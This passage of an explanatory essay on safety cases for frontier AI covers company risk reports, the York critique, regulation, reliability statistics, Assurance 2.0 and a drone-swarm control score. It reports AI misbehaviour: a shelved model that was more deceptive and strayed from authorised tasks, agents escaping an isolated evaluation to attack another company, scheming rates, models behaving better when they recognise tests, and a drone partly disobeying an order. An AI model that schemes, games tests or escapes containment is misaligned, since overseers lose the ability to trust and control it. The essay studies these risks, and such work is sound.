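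The process can at least stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A review that sometimes blocks a release is better than the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. But outsiders cannot check how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing, or whether its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed comfortably.

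Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version calls for a safety-case review before external release once a model reaches a critical level of capability. It extends the review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research. DeepMind researchers have also published tests for an inability argument, which claims that a model is not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The tests measured whether models could evade monitoring and understand their own situation well enough to scheme. The company does not routinely publish the full reviews, so readers can examine its method more easily than its decisions.

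In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an outside organization, ran a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents start running without permission inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Assessing them all in the same way makes it harder for each company to choose the questions it can answer best.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked another company, as METR later confirmed. The incident is a defeater for any safety case that assumed such isolation.

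### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues think the frontier companies and their researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. The usual justification for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports their use in AI only if AI developers also adopt the techniques that produced it.

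The main missing technique is controlling hazards from the start of development. To show that a jet engine is safe, engineers cite both its final tests and the design decisions that reduced particular dangers. Feakins and colleagues want a similar record for a frontier model, beginning before training, with a log of hazards and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. They also criticise other researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture apply mainly to weak systems, arguing that a careful organisation is more necessary when a model is more capable.

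The top goal of their worked case, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events it considers are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers what the developers did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

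The reasoning about weapons knowledge goes like this:

1. The model learns dangerous facts from its training data. Developers can filter the data but cannot remove everything, because there is too much of it.
2. They train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. They add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
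4. The person responsible decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat the remaining scheming as a possible residual risk. But a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 incidents in a million similar situations, so the developer would need to show that these incidents are harmless or that another safeguard would catch them.

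The case is an illustration and leaves parts for developers to complete. It improves the structure more than the evidence, which comes largely from the same frontier research that the paper criticises. The paper also objects that other researchers define hazards too narrowly by considering only catastrophes, but its own top goal is limited to catastrophes too. The BIG argument, which Habli developed with other York colleagues, is broader because it considers other ethical issues alongside safety. BIG stands for "balanced", "integrated" (it joins the technical and social parts of the argument) and "grounded" (in established safety practice).

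Catastrophic risks are also hard to evaluate with ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, and no model could pass. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule works for an oil platform, but it leaves open who may decide that a further precaution against extinction costs too much.

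Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can handle the complexity of general-purpose neural networks well. Under their proposal, proofs would therefore still play a small role, as they do in Anthropic's reports.

### Replies from frontier safety researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports rather than safety cases, because writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects". A company that must argue for safety has a motive to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which was also Haddon-Cave's reason for preferring "risk cases". Bowen and colleagues (2025) feared that a single compelling safety case would let a company stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that both objections describe bad safety cases, since work on a proper one continues until the system is retired.

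Anthropic's reports provide some evidence for Greenblatt's view. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because the August edition disclosed alarming facts that the company could have withheld. However, the new name did not prevent the weak argument that METR found in the February report's section on research, or the overconfident wording in the August report. Independent reviewers with access to the private evidence exposed both problems, and such reviewers would be just as useful for a safety case.

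Frontier researchers can also answer that AI models differ from jet engines in ways that justify some of the attention to testing. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot complete the hazard analysis beforehand. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which an engine does not do. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) acknowledges that many problems remain open, including which top-level goal to use.

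The two groups differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's February report covers incentives in training, tests before release and monitoring afterwards, so its argument is no longer only about deployment. However, the report lacks the York group's continuous record of hazards and decisions, and it concerns models that already exist.

### What company frameworks and the law require

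A wider survey suggests that Anthropic's reports are more thorough than the policies behind most frontier models. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. The risk reduction criteria include assurance processes, where a company should explain how it will show that a model is safe once the model's limited abilities are no longer enough reassurance.

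The twelve frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would score 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a level of capability at which the company would pause development. Without such a limit, a safety case has no fixed standard to meet, and "acceptably safe" can mean whatever the company has achieved. The scores measure written policies, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its policy.

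The law has begun to require some of these documents:

| | What the developer must do | How close it comes to a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Send regulators a framework and a report on each model, with reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Close: it calls for a claim, an argument, evidence and conditions under which the argument would fail |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model | Partial: it requires disclosure, not an argument that the risk is acceptable |
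| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Partial, for much the same reason |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Most large developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The model report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions amount to a list of defeaters.

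California's law is directly relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's redactions. It allows the largest developers to remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires them to summarize for the state the risks from using models internally, where automated research would take place. Anthropic notes that its risk reports may meet some legal requirements but are not designed to meet all of them.

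These laws require a frontier developer to write down its reasoning or disclose its assessments, but it can release a model without these regulators' approval. Under the regime that followed Piper Alpha, operators needed the regulator's acceptance before they could operate.

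## How much confidence a proof adds

Even if a perfect proof supported Anthropic's risk reports, the remaining risk would depend on how likely the proof's assumptions were to be false.

Suppose a proof rules out a certain failure as long as its modelling assumptions hold. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that they do not hold, in which case the system would fail once in every 1,000 uses. The overall failure rate is

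0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. If the target is one in a million, the system misses it by a factor of ten, although the proof has no mistakes. Checking the proof with a second tool would not help. The engineers would have to cut their doubt about the assumptions from 1% to 0.1%, or add a safeguard that lowers the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 when the assumptions are false.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the general formula for risk. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is P times the risk if it is correct, plus (1 − P) times the risk if it is not.

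The average can describe two different situations. An assumption may fail occasionally, like a warehouse floor that is wet for 1% of the robot's journeys. A million uses would then produce about ten failures. Or the assumption may be either true or false for every robot, such as the braking rate that the manufacturer measured. There is then a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1,000. The average is ten either way, but tests would reveal a wrong braking rate much sooner. If the rate were wrong, about 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of producing a failure. With the occasional wet floor, the same chance would require about 300,000 tests.

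### What testing alone can show

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million tests. If one test fails, the same bound requires about 4.7 million tests.

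Aviation's target is no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. Driverless cars have the same difficulty, since deaths are too rare for their road record to show a reduction yet.

The 3/n rule also depends on several conditions:

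- The tests are independent, so that passing one does not make passing the next more likely.
- The tests resemble real use, with each situation about as common as it will be in service.
- The system does not change between the tests and real use.
- The testers notice every failure.

Suppose the engineers run 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the system always does the same thing in the same scenario. They have a million results but only 1,000 independent tests, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. Even small departures from independence can matter, according to research summarised in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run of successes can eventually lower the confidence of an assessor with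 certain prior beliefs.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates the second condition. Suppose it misbehaves once in every 1,000 real uses but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises every test, it will pass all three million, and the engineers will calculate a bound 1,000 times lower than the true rate. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests and treats the rest as real use, only the rest count, and the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). At r = 99%, the engineers need 100 times as many tests for the same bound. They also need evidence about r, which is hard to get from a model that may hide that it recognises a test.

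A proof about the software around the model avoids this weakness. If engineers prove that a gateway never sends a file to an unapproved address, the proof covers every request the model could make, both in tests and in real use.

### Adding belief from a proof to test results

Three million tests may be too many to run, but engineers seldom start with no knowledge of the system. Bayesian inference combines what they believed before testing with the test results. It ordinarily needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one in such detail.

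Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose that, because of a proof, an assessor is 90% sure that a system can never fail in a certain way. The assessor has no opinion about the failure rate if this is wrong. The target is 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above one in a million, where the system misses the target but is hardest to catch. If b is the target rate and θ is the assessor's initial belief, the confidence after n tests without a failure is

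θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

With θ = 0.9 and n = 750,000, (1 − b)ⁿ is about 0.47. The confidence is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.047), or 95%, with a quarter of the testing needed without the proof.

| Belief before testing that the system cannot fail | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the result depends entirely on the assessor's judgement, so an overconfident assessor could certify an untested system. In the first row, the method requires more tests than the 3/n rule because it gives the probability that this system meets the target. The 3/n rule shows only that a system worse than the bound would probably have failed a test.

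The 90% confidence must also cover the specification, model, tool and operating conditions, not only the proof's logic. If these four conditions for using a proof are independent, the assessor has to be about 97.5% sure of each, since 0.975⁴ is about 0.90.

A less cautious calculation would reduce the required testing further. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) note that early nuclear regulators seemed to presume that protection software was faulty, and typically wanted tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If an assessor were 90% confident that the software had no faults, tests would need to show a rate below only 1 in 100 on the assumption that it was faulty, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. By the 3/n rule, that would take 300 tests instead of 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the assessor must justify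 treating confidence that the software has no faults separately from confidence in its failure rate if it is faulty.

Assessors can also use conservative inference to predict future failure-free operation. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about even, and the chance of another 10n is about 9%. If the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the system had no faults, the worst-case chance of another 10n is about 93%. Most of that figure comes from the initial belief, but this method lets an operator build up experience in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an aircraft type that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year, which would take 10,000 hours of testing beforehand. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second.

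A single failure can undermine the argument because it shows that the system is not fault-free. If the assessor expressed no other belief, the worst-case chance of future success is then zero. Setting one upper limit on the failure rate of a faulty system does not prevent this. In the worst case, systems below the limit would fail too rarely to explain the observed failure, so only systems above it remain, and those might fail almost every time. The assessor therefore needs evidence for how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of at least three ranges, such as below 1 in 100,000, between that and 1 in 1,000, and above 1 in 1,000.

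Salako and Muhammad show that assuming a seemingly neutral prior can replace a large amount of testing. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, reaching about 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed takes 4,602 tests without a failure. When they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range, it takes 46,861 tests, about 42,000 more.

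For AI, the main difficulty is justifying the initial belief. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the method may not apply to systems with learned components, because engineers cannot assure them in the traditional way. A proof about a gateway might justify 90% confidence in the gateway, but it gives no reason to believe that the language model behind it is free of faults.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, makes probability the last thing an assessor considers:

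1. Check the logic of each step, including its side claims.
2. Weigh each piece of evidence separately, by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
3. Search for defeaters and resolve as many as possible.
4. Record the residual doubts and judge whether they are serious, both individually and together.

The second step can expose weak evidence that sounds strong. If 99% of correct systems pass a test but 33% of faulty ones do too, a pass only triples the odds that the system is correct. Assurance 2.0 also separates what engineers measure from what they infer. For example, they can measure that the tests ran every branch of the code, but they need a theory of testing to infer from this that the code contains no hidden functions.

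In the fourth step, Bloomfield and Rushby consider how residual doubts add up. Ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when 100 would not. The evaluators then write a short statement of their decision and the reasons for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can replace these steps, because a strong argument, a thorough search for defeaters and an acceptable set of residual doubts are different achievements. Simple calculations also give lower confidence to more detailed cases. Suppose every claim rests on four others and the assessor is 99% sure of each item at the bottom. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 96% with one layer of argument, 85% with two, 53% with three and 8% with four. Yet engineers often add a layer because several small steps are easier to check than one large one.

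Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying confidences or adding up doubts, but since December 2025 they have advised against both for general use. Their new method first asks how the supporting claims relate to each other. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby get very different results:

| How the three claims support the main one | Calculation | Confidence |
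|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts may be related in any way | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before, which makes the later ones more likely | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risks | Average of the three | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they all deal with the same concerns | Highest of the three | 90% |
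| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The structure of the argument therefore matters more here than any of the three estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider such numbers useful for comparing two versions of an argument, finding an argument's weakest part, or deciding how much effort to spend on a less critical system.

### Faults in the calculations

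Other researchers had proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. Six used theories that measure belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages.

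Most of the inventors had offered only an example in which their method gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods:

- In one method, confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.
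- Other methods could give a high score to an argument with 19 strong claims and one very weak one.
- When a method averages claims, the score can depend on how the author divides them. Claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%.

The last fault is especially worrying because an author could raise the score without learning anything new about the system. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed further validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone recommended them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

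Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method escapes the counterexamples because they check the logic first. If assessors had only 0.01% confidence that the hazard list was complete, they could not accept that claim, and the case would fail before anyone calculated a score. This answers the extreme examples well, but it is less convincing for a claim that reviewers accept with, say, 80% confidence, because averaging it with stronger claims can still hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived because smaller pieces of evidence should each receive less confidence, but this relies on assessors adjusting their estimates correctly. In their report, they defend the method with arguments and worked examples, not with the experiments that Graydon and Holloway wanted.

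In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), some practitioners also doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". The paper describes a simpler measure that counts defeaters, so that 8|10 means the engineers have resolved eight of the ten they found. This avoids invented probabilities, but it does not show how serious the two unresolved defeaters are, and a team that stopped searching after resolving the first eight would have a perfect 8|8.

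### Numbers for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the older Assurance 2.0 calculations to a small, seven-component part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the main claim of that part, each component needed 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the claim would be only 70%. A full safety case might have 70 such components, and each would need 99.93% confidence to reach the same 95% overall.

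The paper also tried to make the individual estimates more consistent. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers used language models in place of experts so that others could repeat the process and read the reasoning. However, models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

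One of the paper's examples concerns a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The estimated chances were 48% that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, 81% that staff would then update the safety case within five days, and 56% that they would take the system offline within another day. All three have to happen, so the chance of success is

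0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%.

Adding up the doubts instead gives 52% + 19% + 44% = 115%, which leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example in 2025 and found that multiplication was exactly right, because each estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. The calculation is useful even if the estimates are rough. Raising detection to 90% would still give the plan only a 41% chance of success, so the developer would also have to remove the system faster.

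The paper reports that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, but suggests that trying to obtain them could improve a safety case. It proposes using several different arguments for the same claim, or putting a probability into the claim. "The chance of serious harm is at most 1%" is easier to support than "there is no unacceptable risk", and a decision-maker can see what it permits. The paper also recommends having people outside the company look for flaws in the case.

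### When a proof and a test share an error

A second line of evidence adds the most confidence when it would fail for different reasons than the first. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and automatic code analysis provides 90%. If the doubts are independent, the probability that both methods are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

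They then suppose the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent enough, and multiply to get 89.5%. That figure is too low, because testing alone already gave 95%. If the analysis adds nothing when independence fails, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99.05%.

A proof and a test can be nearly independent in some respects. A bug in the proof checker is unlikely to make a real robot pass a stopping test, and a faulty stopwatch does not affect a proof. But both often depend on the same specification. If a refund policy permits $500 when the company meant $50, a proof can show that the software never refunds more than $500, and every test will pass too if the testers take the expected answers from that policy.

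Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, in which case both the proof and the tests mislead. If the specification is right, there is a 2% chance that the proof misleads for some other reason and a 5% chance that the tests do. Considered separately, the proof has a 3% chance of misleading and the tests about 6%. Someone who assumed independence would multiply these and get 0.18%. The true chance that both mislead is

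0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.1%,

about six times as high. More tests of the same kind, or a more careful proof, could never bring it below 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby explored a similar problem with a Bayesian network in which testers derive the expected results from the specification. A faulty system passed the tests 33% of the time. When the engineers first had to show that the specification was clear enough to test against, the figure fell to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the input figures, so only the direction of the change is informative.

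Testers can make tests more independent of a proof by checking the outcome that matters instead of the property in the theorem. A test of whether the warehouse robot stops within 1.5 m uses the same specification as the proof, so the robot would pass even though it can hit someone who walks towards it. A test that checks only whether the robot hits a moving dummy could reveal that the specification is wrong.

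## Combining proofs, a safety case and several measures of control

A safety case for an autonomous system often has to show that people can control it, which is too broad a claim for any single proof or test. A commander might be able to stop a drone within a second but know only what it was doing 20 minutes ago. A yes-or-no answer about control hides that difference. Some researchers therefore measure several dimensions of control separately, such as whether corrections take effect, so that each can have its own claim and evidence.

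### Three ways to divide control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop that senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. The system needs "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heating system with a perfect thermostat still lacks this if it is too weak for a blizzard. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit the overall goal.

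Control in this sense also depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. If a driver steals the truck, control passes from the company to the driver.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, look instead for the places where engineers can intervene in a generative model. They describe four nested processes: information moves between tokens within a layer, information passes from layer to layer, the model generates its output step by step, and the model exchanges messages or actions with the outside world. Each step of a slower process requires a complete run of the faster ones inside it. Between layers, for example, a controller can use the model's internal values to estimate how toxic the output will be, then make the smallest change that brings the estimate back into range. In the outermost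 process, a controller can only send another message and observe the response. So far, researchers have designed controllers for each process separately, and nobody has coordinated them.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes six metrics that a commander could watch while military AI agents carry out a mission. These metrics are the easiest to connect to a runtime monitor, but they leave out much of what Chin and colleagues consider, such as whether the commander can still set sensible goals.

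No standard framework exists for control of AI systems. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) says the field lacks a clear layered taxonomy of controls and proposes ten layers, from physical hardware to society. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses four: the single agent, the group of agents, the team of people and agents, and the whole fleet. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) lists five requirements, including that people can interrupt a system and that the interruption stays in force. Even the degree of autonomy has no standard classification or measure, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Anyone writing a safety case therefore has to justify their choice of dimensions as well as the evidence for each.

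### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo's metrics run from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

| Metric | How to calculate it | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|
| n₁: interpretation | 1 − the average distance between what instructions meant and how the agent understood them | 0.7 |
| n₂: correction | (Actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ a target, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.6 |
| n₃: beliefs | 1 − (largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in an assessment ÷ a maximum gap) | 0.6 |
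| n₄: irreversibility | 1 − (budget used ÷ total budget) | 0.3 |
| n₅: synchronisation | 1 − (time since the last checkpoint ÷ a maximum time) | 0.5 |
| n₆: swarm | Share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

For the fourth metric, every action has a score between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0 because it changes nothing, and sending the authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The fifth metric is based on checkpoints, where the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them.

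The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

Sahoo chose the minimum because control is then only as good as its weakest dimension. The score determines how much the agents may do:

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | The commander adds checkpoints and small test corrections, called probes |
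| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets freeze |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents may only protect themselves, and each action needs authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5, and the eight share a limit of 25. Checkpoints are due every 15 minutes.

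At minute 23, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them accept it as real. At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target and marks the sensor feed as compromised. A checkpoint at minute 45 confirms that everything is back to normal.

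| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

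This illustration uses chosen numbers rather than experimental results, so it provides no evidence that the score would work on real drones. It does show that the rules are inconsistent.

### Checking the arithmetic

The target for corrections changes during the mission. At minute 0, the drones make 92% of the intended change and n₂ is 0.92, so the target must be 1.0. At minute 28, the disobedient drone makes 40% of the change and n₂ is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. By minute 33 the target is 1.0 again. Sahoo sets separate pass marks for certification before deployment, 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. These do not explain the figures, because a target of 0.9 would give an n₂ of 1 at minute 0 rather than 0.92.

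With a target of 1.0 throughout, n₂ and the score would both be 0.40 at minute 28, which would put the drones at the very bottom of the restricted level instead of near the top. The change of target also keeps the alert for corrections from sounding, because it sounds only below 0.6. At 0.67, the dashboard would not warn the commander about a drone that had ignored most of an order.

The recovery at minute 45 is impossible under the stated formula. When n₄ is 0.71, a drone has used 0.29 × 5 = 1.45 units of its budget. No action reduces the amount used, so n₄ cannot rise while the budget stays at 5. The score is the lowest metric, so it can be at most 0.71 at minute 45, and the drones should still be under elevated monitoring.

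Renewing the budget would resolve this. In Sahoo's appendix, commanders "authorize budget replenishment", but there is no formula for it, and nobody renews a budget in the scenario. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to raise the drone's budget to at least 10.4, more than double the original. A rule for renewals would need to specify who may approve one and how often, because a budget that a commander can always renew limits very little.

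Two of the rules also conflict. A drone that has used its whole budget of 5 units is supposed to pause and ask for authorisation. But once it has used more than 2 units, n₄ drops below 0.6 and the drone may take only reversible actions, which use none of the budget. A single action uses at most 1 unit, so the drone can never use more than 3 units on its own. It therefore never reaches the pause at 5 units or triggers the alert that sounds when n₄ falls below 0.3.

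Sahoo also makes two smaller errors. By Sahoo's definition, n₆ should be 0.875 when one drone out of eight disobeys, but it stays at 1.0. Sahoo says that the minimum reflects the compound effect of two weak metrics at minute 28, but in the published figures the score equals n₃ and would be 0.58 even if every correction had worked perfectly.

Formal methods are good at catching such faults. In a theorem prover, an engineer would have to define the target once, as a fixed number or an exact function of the correction's size. The prover would reject the score of 0.86 because it contradicts a simple theorem about budgets that never refill. A model checker would show that no sequence of ordinary actions leads to the pause. Neither tool could determine whether the "distance" between two meanings measures anything real, and Sahoo lists designing that measure among the unsolved problems.

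### One claim for each dimension

Suppose the engineers repair these faults. They now want to claim that, on surveillance missions of this kind, the drones take no irreversible action beyond what the commander has authorised. They could give each dimension a supporting claim, and add one for the software that enforces the restrictions:

| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No drone exceeds its irreversibility budget | Proof about the code that checks each action | Someone gave a harmful action a low cost |
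| Restrictions take effect before the next action whenever the score falls | Model checking of the switching software | The score reaches the software late |
| The commander's picture of each drone is never older than a set limit | Timing analysis; tests of the radio link | The enemy jams the link |
| Corrections have at least 60% of their intended effect | Statistical tests; probes in flight | A drone recognises the probes |
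| Drones report beliefs that differ from the commander's | Tests with planted false data | The commander is the one who is wrong |
| Drones understand instructions as the commander means them | Tests judged by experienced operators | The judges share an assumption that other commanders do not |
| The swarm stays responsive if one drone fails | Simulations with compromised drones | All eight run the same model and fail together |

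The first claim suits a proof because it concerns a simple program. Attempting the proof would reveal another gap, because Sahoo's rule pauses a drone only after it has reached its limit. A drone that had used 4.9 units could take an action that uses 1 more and finish at 5.9. If the code allows an action only when the units already used plus those the action needs are at most 5, the total can never exceed 5. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the one for the email assistant's address list. For the collective budget, the code would have to reserve the units for each action in advance, or several drones could use the last unit at the same time.

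The switching software has few states, so a model checker can examine them all and might find a deadlock. In the scenario, moving to a new position and sending assessment data both use up budget, so they are not fully reversible. If the engineers classed checkpoint reports the same way, the restricted level would require a drone to send these reports and also forbid it from sending them.

Synchronisation needs a worst-case calculation. Suppose a drone takes up to 20 seconds to write its summary, the link takes up to 10 seconds to send it, and the commander takes up to 90 seconds to confirm it. Just before the next confirmation, the commander's picture of that drone could be 15 + 2 = 17 minutes old. But if one commander confirms all eight summaries in turn, confirming the last one could take 12 minutes, and the picture could be 27.5 minutes old. The engineers could shorten the summaries, add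 a second operator or accept a weaker claim.

No one can prove that a language model will obey a correction, so engineers have to support that claim with statistics. If 59 moderate corrections in a row succeed, they can be 95% confident that more than 95% of such corrections would succeed. The tests have to resemble the dangerous case. The drone in the scenario disobeyed after gathering false evidence, so 59 successes with clean data would be little evidence of how it behaves when its data is false.

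It also helps to know whether a controller can produce the desired behaviour at all. Amo Alonso and Pavone estimate this by sampling many dialogues with a model. If engineers divide the possible behaviour into 20 ranges, 117 randomly chosen dialogues give them at least a 95% chance of finding every range that a dialogue has at least a 5% chance of reaching. In one test, users tried to make a small model's writing more or less formal over five turns, and barely half of the scale was reachable from most starting points. This result may not carry over to very different conversations because the method samples its starting points from a distribution, although Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that such guarantees do not depend on any particular distribution of prompts.

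Interpretation depends most on human judgement. Before deployment, operators write down what each test instruction means, a red team adds misleading context, and evaluators compare the drone's understanding with the intended meaning. Sahoo's metric averages the results, which can hide serious errors. If a drone understood 95 of 100 instructions perfectly and the other five not at all, n₁ would be 0.95, the same as at the start of the mission, even if all five were orders to abort. A better claim would set a separate limit for each type of instruction. The scenario also updates n₁ during the flight, but Sahoo defines it only through tests before deployment and does not explain how to measure it in the air.

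### When the score falls

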